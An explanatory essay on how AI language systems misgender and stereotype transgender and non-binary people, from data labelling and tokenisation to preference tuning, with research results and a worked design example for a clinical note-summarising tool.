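Software that detects toxic language learns from sentences that people have labelled as toxic or acceptable. The labels are unreliable for insults that a group has reclaimed and its members now use for themselves, because the same word could be abuse when a hostile stranger uses it. Veloso and colleagues told their labellers to accept, for example, a speaker who recalls being called queer at school and adds that the classmates were right.

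Labellers often can't tell whether a sentence's author belongs to the group in question, because a single sentence seldom contains that information. The 33 volunteers in the project mostly agreed with the lead researcher about whether a sentence was harmful, but their agreement on whether its author belonged to that group was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

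Veloso and colleagues tested four classifiers on 790 sentences with queer slang, half of them harmful. The best overall caught 80% of the harmful sentences, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 31% of the harmless ones. Dolma's classifier flagged only about 6% of the harmless sentences but missed 71% of the harmful ones. A developer choosing between these two to filter training data would either lose much of a community's own language or train the model on most of the abuse.

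Participants in Dev and colleagues' survey pointed out that labellers may also fail to recognise non-binary people or pay attention to them. In one example from the survey, a passage mentions the footballer Alice Smith's team and then uses "they" for Smith, the top scorer. The software linked "they" to the team. A labeller who has never met anyone who uses "they" could make the same mistake, which would then enter the training data as the right answer. Developers often settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote, so a labeller who knows better may be outvoted.

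### Described by others

A group can be well represented in a model's training data and still have little say in how the model describes it. In October 2026 QueerAF, a British LGBTQ+ news publication, reported an investigation into how chatbots talk about transgender people. According to *Revealed* (Parsons, 2026), the researcher Chloe Turner put 168 questions to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The questions covered history, safety, policy, healthcare, personal experience and politics, and drew on a survey of QueerAF's readers. The chatbots used at least one legal or medical term in 94% of their 504 answers.

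Requiring only one such term sets a very low bar. Some of the questions were about healthcare or policy, and a good answer about toilets in English schools has to mention the law. It is also difficult to explain why some people are transgender without using a word like "biological". The 94% therefore doesn't show how often chatbots treat being transgender as a problem. Questions that had nothing to do with law or medicine would provide better evidence. QueerAF's *In the ‘room of one’ that AI chats create* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks what "non-binary" means and might get a paragraph on the legal definition of biological sex. Separate percentages for such questions and for answers about another minority would make the finding much easier to interpret.

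The investigation's other results were better than QueerAF had expected. It rated four in five answers as fully accurate and two-thirds as containing nothing acutely harmful. These favourable ratings are more credible because QueerAF bans generative AI from its journalism and published the results alongside an appeal for new members, but they still depend on QueerAF's idea of harm.

QueerAF's *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026) mainly criticises whose knowledge the chatbot answers contain. It reports that about a fifth of the answers with legal or medical terms drew on the Cass Review, a 2024 review of gender services for young people in England, and that only a handful mentioned that people dispute it. When asked about the risk that transgender women pose in public toilets, Claude called it statistically negligible, then set out the arguments of campaigners on both sides. QueerAF objects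 to this balance. Others would call it an accurate account of a British controversy, and a chatbot that left out the controversy could mislead someone about the rules they face.

Turner argues, more convincingly, that an answer can cite real rulings and reports and still be distorted because it leaves out what transgender people know about their own lives. In one test, a fictional mother asked Gemini whether it was normal for her transgender child's school to offer a choice between the toilets for the sex recorded at birth and a separate, individual one. Gemini said it was, and advised her not to object to the rule but to make sure the individual toilet was practical. A parent who had been through the same thing might have answered quite differently. Such omissions could result from a quality filter that selects news reports over first-person writing, though nobody has shown that filters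 are responsible.

An earlier study, *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, had more favourable results. It examined how two popular language models answered real questions about trans identity from the website Quora. Drawing on their own knowledge of the trans community, the researchers found supportive answers even to highly transphobic questions, but also some highly transphobic answers.

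### Whether more data would help

If groups are harmed by being missing from the data, the obvious remedy is to add them. Veloso and colleagues tried this on a small scale by further training a language model on about 2,700 of their slang sentences. The model became better at predicting the sentences they had held back from training. It also improved on WinoQueer, which tests whether a model rates demeaning statements as more likely when they are about queer people than about straight or cisgender people. A model with no preference would score 50%, and this one scored 51%.

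That near-perfect result is an average in which errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The score was 23% for gay people and 88% for non-binary people. The score for non-binary people had also improved, but the model still preferred the demeaning statement about them nearly nine times out of ten.

The researchers had also checked every sentence by hand and left out the harmful ones, so their experiment supports adding carefully chosen text rather than more unfiltered web text. In Dev and colleagues' GloVe experiment, the words closest to "man" included "good" and "great", while those closest to "transman" included "dishonest" and "careless". The numbers for such a rare word are unreliable, but more text of the same kind would only strengthen the association.

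Even a dataset that represents the population exactly will contain few examples from very small groups, such as the non-binary people who use "xe". QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026) quotes the anthropologist Mary Gray as saying that AI "learns from what shows up most often". A developer who wants a model to handle neopronouns will therefore probably have to include more of them than a representative sample would.

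Dev and colleagues considered the Non-Binary Wiki as a source for the extra text. The wiki does use neopronouns as pronouns, but it consists mostly of short biographies and leans towards Western cultures. If a developer repeated it often enough to affect a model, the model would learn neopronouns mostly from a few volunteers' writing.

### The risk of being counted

People who would benefit from better data may also have reason not to be included in it. Participants in Dev and colleagues' survey feared that a system that links information from different sources could reveal that someone is transgender or display their former name. Gururangan and colleagues warn that recording authors' demographics on a large scale would be invasive surveillance. Deas and colleagues note that collecting more African American Language without its speakers' consent could endanger their privacy.

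Researchers have responded by collecting or sharing less. Dodge and colleagues thought it ethically questionable to work out who had written a page, so they studied dialects and mentions of identities instead. Veloso and colleagues share 121 of their sentences only on request because they considered them open to misuse. This caution protects people, but it also makes the evidence on filtering indirect, because nobody can measure what share of transgender authors' writing a filter removes without knowing which authors are transgender.

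Disabled people face the same dilemma. The European Disability Forum's *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) warns that biased AI can harm them. Checking whether a hiring program unfairly rejects disabled applicants requires knowing who is disabled, and usually in what way. A program that analyses video interviews might fail deaf applicants but work well for wheelchair users, and records with only a yes-or-no answer about disability would group the two together. More detailed records make bias easier to find but also reveal more about each person.

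The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, generally prohibits the use of certain sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The AI Act contained an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but as the law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it covered only the providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes many hiring programs. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI widened the exception and entered into force on 27 July 2026, the date given in *Rewriting the rules of AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

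The exception is now in Article 4a. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by another law firm, Cuatrecasas, sets out the conditions. A company may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse of the data, keep them secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias. DLA Piper notes that companies must meet all the safeguards. The exception now also covers companies that make or use other AI systems and models, which should include the makers of ordinary chatbots. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January for a strict necessity test and a clearly limited scope.

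The GDPR does not list gender identity as sensitive data. A record that someone is transgender may still count as sensitive if, for example, it reveals something about their health, and the ordinary rules on personal data apply in any case. A company that wants to check how it treats transgender people therefore has to work out which rules cover each piece of information it collects.

The requirement to try other data first is sensible, because many tests don't need personal details. Dev and colleagues used invented sentences to find that BERT misgenders people. But invented sentences can't show whether a hiring program rejects transgender applicants more often than others. To find that out, the company has to ask real applicants whether they are transgender, and Article 4a doesn't oblige them to answer. Those with the most to fear from disclosure are the least likely to answer. The company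 may also have to ask again whenever it updates the program, since by then it should have deleted the earlier answers.

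## How training disadvantages small groups

Even a model trained on accurate, representative and carefully labelled data could work badly for small groups, because ordinary training methods favour whatever is common. They minimise the average error, split rare words into fragments and pool everyone's opinions of the model's replies.

### Minimising the average error

The error that training reduces, on average, is called the loss. Imagine a very simple model that has to give everybody the same number. The right answer is 0 for 99% of people and 1 for the other 1%. Under squared error, a person's loss is the square of the distance between the model's answer and the right one, so the average loss for an answer θ is

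0.99 × θ² + 0.01 × (1 − θ)².

The average loss is smallest when θ is the average of the right answers, 0.01. The loss is then 0.0001 for someone in the majority and about 0.98 for someone in the minority, nearly 10,000 times as much. An answer of 0.5 would give both groups a loss of 0.25, but it would raise the average loss from 0.01 to 0.25, so training moves away from it. Doubling the minority's share of the data would only reduce the loss for someone in the minority to 0.96.

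Language models are trained with a loss that depends on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If 1% of people use a certain pronoun and the model can't predict which people, it minimises its loss by giving that pronoun a probability of 1%. That probability is accurate, but a program that always outputs the most likely word will never output the pronoun.

In both examples, the model can't tell the groups apart. If the input contains a cue, such as a sentence saying that someone uses "xe", a large enough model can learn a separate rule for it. Averaging should therefore do the most harm when there is no cue, or when the cue is so rare that learning it barely reduces the average loss.

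Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) argue in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that the harm may also grow over time, because people stop using a system that serves them badly and the company then retrains it on data from those who stayed. They simulated two groups of 1,000 users and a classifier that at first served both about equally well. By chance it did slightly worse for one group, so some of that group's members left, and the next version suited the remaining users better. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from that group was left.

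Hashimoto and colleagues also trained autocomplete systems on tweets, using different mixtures of African American English and the English associated with white Americans. They had online workers retype tweets using these systems, collected feedback from 1,000 of them and used it to simulate which users would leave. With ordinary training, users in the minority gave a median satisfaction score of 3.7 out of 5, and about 70% would have continued. A method that concentrates on the worst-served examples raised these figures to 4.0 and 85%. The workers were copying tweets in an assigned dialect, and nobody left, so the experiment makes the feedback loop plausible but doesn't show it happening. The loop also matters less for a language model that learns mostly from web pages, since people who are badly served by a chatbot don't stop writing web pages as a result.

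### Splitting rare words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Many developers build this vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several.

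*Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) examines how tokenizers split pronouns. "His" and "her" are single tokens, but "xir" becomes "x" and "ir", and "faer" becomes "fa" and "er". The forms of "he" and "she" take 1.20 tokens on average, and those of nine neopronouns take 1.87. Among the forms of "he" and "she", only "himself" and "herself" split, and they split into meaningful words. A fragment like "ir" occurs inside many unrelated words, so the model learns a mixture of their meanings for it.

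The researchers tested Pythia, a family of small open models. Each test sentence stated a person's pronouns and then left a blank, and the model chose from several pronouns in the same grammatical form. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was right 96.8% of the time for "he" and 0.7% for "xe". A model 20 times larger did no better on "xe". When the options included ungrammatical versions such as "the xe" or "those xe", the smallest model chose one of them 85% of the time, apparently because it had not learned that "xe" was a pronoun.

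To test whether the fragments were the cause, Ovalle and colleagues gave every form of "xe" its own token. They then trained the model further on Wikipedia biographies in which "xe" replaced 10% of the "he" and "she" pronouns. The table shows the share of blanks that each version filled correctly.

| Version of the smallest model | "he" | "she" | "xe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 96.8% | 71.6% | 0.7% |
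| Usual tokens, whole model trained | 89.6% | 86.1% | 14.5% |
| New tokens, whole model trained | 94.8% | 83.5% | 37.8% |
| Usual tokens, only the token layer trained | 86.5% | 72.9% | 16.8% |
| New tokens, only the token layer trained | 85.0% | 72.2% | 53.6% |

The second and third versions were trained on the same biographies and differed only in their tokens, so this is good evidence that splitting the words causes some of the misgendering. It isn't the only cause, because extra examples helped even with the usual tokens, and "xe", unlike "xem" and "xir", was already a single token. Even the best run in the study, in which half the pronouns were forms of "xe", got only 58.4% of the blanks right.

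The most successful version in the table also got worse at "he", by about 12 percentage points. Ovalle and colleagues consider this an acceptable loss for helping the worst-served group, but add that the right balance depends on the stakeholders. A more practical drawback is that people keep inventing pronouns, and a developer would have to add tokens for each new set.

### Pooling preferences

Preference tuning pools the choices of many raters. Suppose a user wants a short biography of a colleague who uses "xe". Reply A calls the colleague "they" and reply B uses "xe". Among the raters, 95% find A easier to read and choose it with probability 0.7. The other 5% care about the colleague's pronouns and choose B with probability 0.9, so they choose A with probability 0.1. The pooled preference for A is

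0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67.

Developers usually turn such choices into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) still describes as widely used. It gives each reply a reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Setting this equal to 0.67 gives a reward gap of ln(0.67/0.33) ≈ 0.71.

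The developers then tune the model to maximise reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this step. The best solution makes a reply's probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward. If the reference model gave A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of A become e^7.08, or about 1,190 to 1, so the tuned model gives B about 0.08% of the time.

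B won a third of the comparisons but appears in about 0.08% of replies. Without the small group's ratings, that figure would have been 0.02%. Most of the loss comes from the low penalty weight, β, which makes the model almost always give the answer that a modest majority preferred. With β at 1, the model would give B 33% of the time, matching the pooled ratings.

A higher penalty weight has a disadvantage too, because it preserves any imbalance in the reference model. If 90% of raters prefer B but the reference model gives it only 1% of the time, a model tuned with β = 1 gives B only about 8% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the tuned model never gives a reply that the reference model never gave, whatever the raters prefer. It calls this "preference collapse" and warns that it could make a model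 discard minority opinions completely.

Some developers first train a separate reward model on the ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly. *BA-DPO* (2026) points out that both methods treat every comparison as a noisy but unbiased measurement of quality. Hiring more raters reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that most raters share.

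Developers also can't detect the disagreement from the pooled choices. A preference of 0.67 for A could come from the two groups above or from a population in which everyone chooses A with probability 0.67. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't distinguish such cases, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three replies.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. They also derived a minimum distance between the result and what a particular group wants. This minimum rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters, η, shrinks. But it is proportional to 1 − η, which is 0.95 for a group of 5% and 0.995 for a group of 0.5%, so it is almost the same for both if their preferences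 are equally distinctive. They therefore proved that small groups lose something, but not how much worse off the smallest ones are.

Their experiments give a better idea of how large the disadvantage is. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with conflicting preferences, trained a reward model on the pooled choices, and checked how often it agreed with each group. The last column is the average of the two results, weighted by group size.

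| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

For a group making up one in three raters, the reward model did slightly worse than guessing, which would score 50%. When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the model usually favoured the reply that the minority disliked, yet its weighted average score was marginally higher than when the groups were equal. However, these raters were simulated and deliberately given opposed tastes. Real groups agree about many replies, and pooling their ratings does not disadvantage a group where they agree.

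Some evidence also suggests that a model's biases don't come entirely from its raters' pooled ratings. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined five strong reward models whose preference data partly overlapped. On a test that links occupations with gendered pronouns, the models were not all biased in the same direction, which suggests that much depends on the individual training run. One model that looked almost unbiased on that test had the strongest preference of the five for gender stereotypes on another. This evidence mainly concerns men and women.

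### Before and after preference tuning

Companies use preference tuning partly to make models less harmful, which could include reducing prejudice against transgender and non-binary people. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) compared 16 versions of Llama and Pythia models at different stages of training. The models continued 90,000 sentence openings, such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and". A classifier then labelled whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how much higher the rate of negative portrayals was, in percentage points, for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse identities than for men and women.

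| Model | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Preference tuning alone clearly narrowed the gap in the two Pythia models. The researchers count Llama 7B as a third success, but its improvement of 0.2 points is well within the margin of error. The gap more than doubled in Llama 13B. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning, did worse than preference tuning alone in all four models and left three of them with a wider gap than they started with.

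Preference data include insults and sexual material to show a model what to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning on these data may teach the model to imitate harmful content, because it uses only the chosen replies, some of which may contain such content. Preference tuning also uses the rejected replies, comparing them with the chosen ones. Ovalle and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They also found few relevant examples in three preference datasets. A search for terms such as "transgender" and "non binary" returned 1,043 examples in one, 250 in another and 12 in the third. Many in the largest set came from Reddit, including arguments about transgender athletes.

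The classifier labels a broad range of portrayals as negative. Many of the continuations that became more negative were about hardship or rejection, such as a bigender person who fears their employer will fire them. It is a problem if a model adds hardship almost every time it mentions a transgender person, even though each story may be sympathetic or realistic.

The researchers also tested the reward signal, which is how much DPO had raised or lowered the probability of a statement. They took stigmatising statements from WinoQueer, the test of demeaning claims about queer people, and paired versions about gender minorities with versions about men or women. All eight tuned models favoured the version about gender minorities more than half the time, though one did so in only 50.7% of cases, which could be chance. For Llama 13B, the figure was 91.5% after both kinds of tuning.

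In the other three pairs of models, however, the version with both kinds of tuning did better on this test than the version with DPO alone, the reverse of the result for continuations. This may be because the reward signal measures only change from the reference model, which already contains any prejudice the model picked up during supervised fine-tuning. An auditor who checked only the reward signal could therefore miss that prejudice.

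All the DPO models used a penalty weight of 0.1, as in the example of the two replies. The results fit the idea that tuning amplifies small leanings, but they don't isolate the effect of pooling, since nobody varied the mix of raters. They are stronger evidence that a model's starting point matters. The developers of leading chatbots were also poorly placed to notice such leanings, because the bias tests in use focused mainly on men and women. The researchers found this by reviewing the public documentation of 15 top-performing model families.

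### Pronouns in newer models

The best evidence of improvement comes from a pronoun test called MISGENDERED. Each item gives a person's name and all five forms of their pronoun, such as "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", followed by a sentence with a gap for the pronoun. In the original 2023 study, language models averaged 75.9% accuracy for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns.

*Do They Understand Them* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on five newer models. The first three columns of figures are for models given no worked examples.

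| Model | "he" | "they" | "xe" | "xe", with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 98.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 71.5% | 97.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 92.6% |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet scored at least 92.9% on all eight neopronouns in the test, and Claude scored higher on "xe" than on "he". Tang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek scored low because its training data contained too little English. That seems unlikely, because DeepSeek scored lower on "he" than on "xe". Its errors probably came from misinterpreting the task, since giving it a few examples fixed most of them.

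These results bear mainly on tokenisation. The best models handle neopronouns well even though they are still rare, so any harm from splitting them into fragments is not permanent. Weaker models still show signs of this harm. Without examples, Qwen2.5-72B's average accuracy across all pronouns was 98.7% on forms like "he" and "xe" but only 57.2% on forms like "himself" and "xemself", which tend to be longer and to split more. The test provides little evidence about averaging, because the prompt lists every form and the model only has to choose the right one.

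Tang and colleagues also reversed the task, giving the models sentences such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and asking them to classify the person as most likely male, female or non-binary. With gender-neutral names, all five models classified people referred to by neopronouns as non-binary at least 99.5% of the time. With typically male names, the rate fell to 65.7% for Qwen-Turbo and 70.1% for DeepSeek, as though the name's usual gender had outweighed the pronoun. Averaging would produce this kind of error, since names reliably indicate gender for most people.

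Some answers marked wrong on the reversed task may not be mistakes. Claude scored 41.7% when a person with a typically female name used "he", because the test accepts only "male" as correct. Some non-binary people use "he", so "non-binary" would also have been a defensible answer.

Researchers are extending such tests to models that process speech. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) has a model describe a speaker's voice and records whether the description mainly uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. It warns that a model that can't perceive gender may pick pronouns arbitrarily and misgender people more often. The model could avoid guessing by using "they" or no pronoun.

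### When the pronoun is easy to overlook

People rarely state their pronouns in everyday writing. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts, either as journalism or to make them funnier. The texts were mostly messages, emails and notes by 100 writers from Ireland, India and the United States. The models misgendered a text's main person less than 5% of the time when the text used "he" or "she" for that person, but they often introduced "he" or "she" when it used "they" or no pronoun.

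The added pronouns followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral nouns such as "healthcare worker", the models used "he" more often than "she". In one text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o's version refers to "her husband". In another, the writer has just met a neighbour called Mr. Jackson and says "They seem fine", and Gemini turned this into a remark about "the Jacksons".

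Some of the errors Kotek and colleagues count are debatable. Their scoring appears to count it as an error when the model writes "he" about someone's husband and the original had no pronoun, which would help explain why family terms and titles had some of the highest error rates. The changes from "they" to "she" or "he" are more serious, because the correct pronoun was in the original.

This is roughly what one would expect from averaging. A strong, common cue such as "she" is enough for the model to keep using the right pronoun, and without one it falls back on the most frequent pattern. "They" is a weak cue because it often refers to several people. The test left out neopronouns, so it can't show whether the high MISGENDERED scores would carry over to a rewriting task. An assistant that rewrites emails well for nearly everyone could still regularly change the pronouns of people who use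 "they".

### Associations that direct questions miss

Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, found a similar contrast between explicit and implicit tests when they examined seven models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly. But when they had to attach either "transgender" or "cisgender" to each word in a series of good and bad words, most attached the bad ones more often to "transgender", particularly words about appearance, risk and truthfulness.

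The models then acted as schedulers, choosing which of two fictional patients, one cisgender and one transgender, would get a single medical appointment. The OpenAI and Google models favoured the transgender patient for mental health care and for tests for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Most models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology and breast care, although many transgender men need the same care. One model excluded a transgender patient from an ultrasound on the mistaken assumption that gender-affirming care had made it unnecessary.

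Adding symptoms of equal urgency reduced these differences but didn't remove them. Asking for an explanation made many of the gynaecology choices more even, but it had little effect on those for infections, and in mental health it sometimes increased the preference for the transgender patient.

The design probably exaggerates how strongly stereotypes influence the models, because they had to choose one patient. A model that slightly favours one answer and always gives its likeliest answer will choose the same kind of patient every time. But a real scheduling program with one free slot would also have to choose, and its choice would affect patients however slight the preference behind it. The results are consistent with the view that tuning teaches a model what to say when someone asks about fairness while leaving many of its earlier associations in place. The study can't confirm this because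 it did not compare the models before and after tuning.

All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The scores on stated pronouns suggest that such errors can disappear within a few years. Stereotypes that appear only in indirect tests seem less likely to do so, since few developers check for them.

### What users notice

Benchmarks also miss replies that use the right pronoun but are unpleasant to read. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 people, nine of them non-binary or transgender, about stories that ChatGPT had written in February 2024 using GPT-3.5. That model is now very old, so the interviews are better evidence of what people objected to than of how chatbots write today.

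The researchers used ChatGPT to generate 40 stories each about a man, a woman, a non-binary person and simply "a person". ChatGPT always used "they" for the non-binary characters, so it would have passed a test of pronoun use. But the stories about them kept returning to identity. The characters struggled with misgendering, and one found that a car's versatility reflected "their fluid identity". Non-binary and transgender participants called such stories condescending and stereotypical, and one said that they reduced a person to a struggle.

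Pooling preferences might have done little harm here. Most of the men also thought the stories dwelt too much on the character's identity, although two saw nothing wrong with them. The women were critical too, but fewer of them took offence. If these 25 people had rated the stories against less stereotyped ones, the majority would probably have made the same choices as the minority. However, they had all come to an interview about gender and bias, and ordinary raters might pay less attention.

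The stories about "a person" are a harder case for preference tuning. The main character was "she" in 22 of them and "he" in 15, and had no pronoun in the other three. Men tended to find these stories typical or well constructed, while three of the non-binary and transgender participants were offended by the lack of diversity. Raters normally compare two stories at a time, so they have no reason to mark one down because its main character is a woman or a man. The absence of non-binary characters is visible only across many stories.

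## Turning a value into requirements and tests

A developer can test for condescending stories only after deciding what a respectful story would be. This decision is part of operationalising a value, which Shahin and colleagues define as identifying a value and making it concrete enough to implement, validate, verify and measure in software. Verifying software means checking that it meets its written requirements, while validating it means checking that it does what people need, which it may fail to do even if it meets every requirement.

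Shahin and colleagues found 51 published methods for this work. Of these, 31 help a team find out what people value, and most apply to the early stages of a project. Few deal with testing, and only 14 come with software that automates any part of the method. A team that knew its users' values would therefore have found little help in checking whether the finished product was consistent with them.

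### Value hierarchies

A value hierarchy is a diagram with a value at the top, general norms below it and specific design requirements at the bottom. Ibo van de Poel proposed it in *Translating values into design requirements* (2013). The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes one of his examples, a cage for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements under that norm include at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

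Moving down the hierarchy is called specification, and each step adds information about the context. To move up, a designer asks what a requirement is for. The floor area is for living space, and living space is for welfare. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, points out that this question can uncover values that nobody has stated. The steps down take judgement because they are not logical deductions. The idea of animal welfare doesn't imply 450 cm², so somebody had to decide that this was enough.

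Van de Poel's criteria for that judgement are that a norm should be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value, and that a requirement should make the norm more specific about where it applies, what it aims at or how to achieve it. In general, a design that meets the requirements should also count as respecting the value. The cage arguably fails this test, since 450 cm² is less than a sheet of A4 paper. When van de Poel gave a lecture on the method, somebody asked whether a person who cares about animal welfare should design such a cage at all. He agreed that the question matters morally but said that his approach doesn't cover it, so an orderly hierarchy doesn't show that a product should be made.

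### A tool that summarises patient notes

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise a patient's earlier notes for the next clinician. One value at stake is respect for the patient's stated gender, but the notes don't reliably record it. *Safety and quality outcomes of same-day discharge for gender-affirming mastectomy* found a wrong pronoun or former name in the records of 22 of 57 patients, although the surgeon's notes contained no such errors. One clinician's note, quoted in *When algorithms infer gender*, described a patient taking testosterone as "a male who is trans female (born female living as male)". A model that relied on the most common pronoun or the words "trans female" could easily misgender these patients.

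A design team might derive three norms from the value and put these requirements under them.

| Norm | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Refer to patients as they ask | The record has separate fields for current name, pronouns, gender identity, legal sex and sex recorded at birth. Patients can enter any pronoun and change it later. The summary takes the name and pronouns from these fields. |
| Don't guess | If the pronoun field is empty, the summary uses the patient's name or "the patient", and no gendered nouns. If older notes conflict with the fields, the summary follows the fields. If a newer note reports a change, the tool prompts a clinician to ask the patient. |
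| Keep the anatomy that care requires | The summary names relevant organs, hormones and operations without attaching a gender to them. It never infers them from the patient's gender. |

The fields follow recommendations described in *Barriers to correct pronoun usage in healthcare settings*. Respondents reported that pronouns were often missing from records, partly because staff didn't ask. Completing the field may not prevent misgendering. In *Experiences of Transgender People Reviewing Their Electronic Health Records, a Qualitative Study*, one patient said that all their psychiatric clinicians misgendered them in every note, although their pronouns were at the top. The tool therefore has to take the pronouns directly from the field. *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, which covers tools that draft notes from recorded consultations, quotes a doctor who dictates a line about the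 patient before entering the room so that the software gets the pronouns right.

The norm about anatomy resembles a rule in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (Xue, Chayko and Singh, 2026), a study that labelled 754 notes from a Boston hospital. The study counted a pronoun, name or gendered description as misgendering if it contradicted the gender stated in the same note. It did not count medically necessary anatomy unless the clinician had paired it with the wrong gender label. "Has a cervix, screening overdue" would be acceptable for a transgender man, but "female, screening overdue" would not.

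The record includes sex recorded at birth mainly for clinical accuracy, whereas the other fields serve a different value. The hierarchy therefore needs a second value at the top.

### A test with a threshold

To test the tool, the team could write 300 fictional records for each of seven groups: cisgender women, cisgender men, transgender women, transgender men, non-binary people who use "they", people who use a neopronoun, and people whose pronoun field is empty. Half the records in each group would include notes with the wrong pronoun. Some records should also mention relatives, because AI tools can confuse one person with another. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient.

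Trained readers would then mark each summary for wrong names, pronouns and gendered nouns, and for missing clinical facts. The pass mark could be no gender errors in any group's 300 summaries. If the tool's true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct summaries in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

A perfect score is thus fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1% on records like these. Real records are messier, so the hospital should keep checking after it introduces the tool.

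The pass mark must apply to each group, because a low overall error rate could hide frequent errors for transgender patients. The team should also report results separately for records with conflicting notes and for each language the hospital uses. *Beyond Time Saved* observes that most published evaluations of AI note-drafting tools have covered mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations.

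Telling a model to avoid misgendering may not be enough to get it past this threshold. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on summaries of fictional meetings in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*. They took instructions from a style guide and revised them after ten native speakers of each language had commented. They then had GPT-4o summarise meetings both with and without the instructions, and native speakers of 27 languages and dialects judged the summaries. The instructions reduced the share of summaries that assumed an unstated gender from 70% to 24%, and the share that got a stated gender wrong from 26% to 14%.

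That is a large improvement, but 14% is still far above 1%. Wrong genders became less common in only about half the languages. Newer models may do better, and English is easier than languages whose nouns and adjectives have a gender. The researchers also found that the instructions slightly improved the quality of the summaries, so respecting gender did not make them less useful.

### When values conflict

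Respect, privacy and clinical accuracy can favour different designs. If every clinical summary for a patient begins with "transgender man", a doctor treating his abdominal pain is more likely to consider pregnancy, but staff treating him for a sprained wrist also learn that he is transgender. If no summary mentions it, his privacy is better protected, but the doctor may miss something dangerous.

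How serious this conflict is depends partly on what privacy means. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions. Privacy as secrecy would mean recording and showing as little as possible. Privacy as control would let the patient decide who sees what. Privacy as contextual integrity would mean sharing information only where people find it appropriate, such as with a doctor but not an employer. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum describes a similar choice in the design of hospital records. Designers might protect privacy by letting each member of staff see certain fields, while a critic might argue that only the patient should have access by default.

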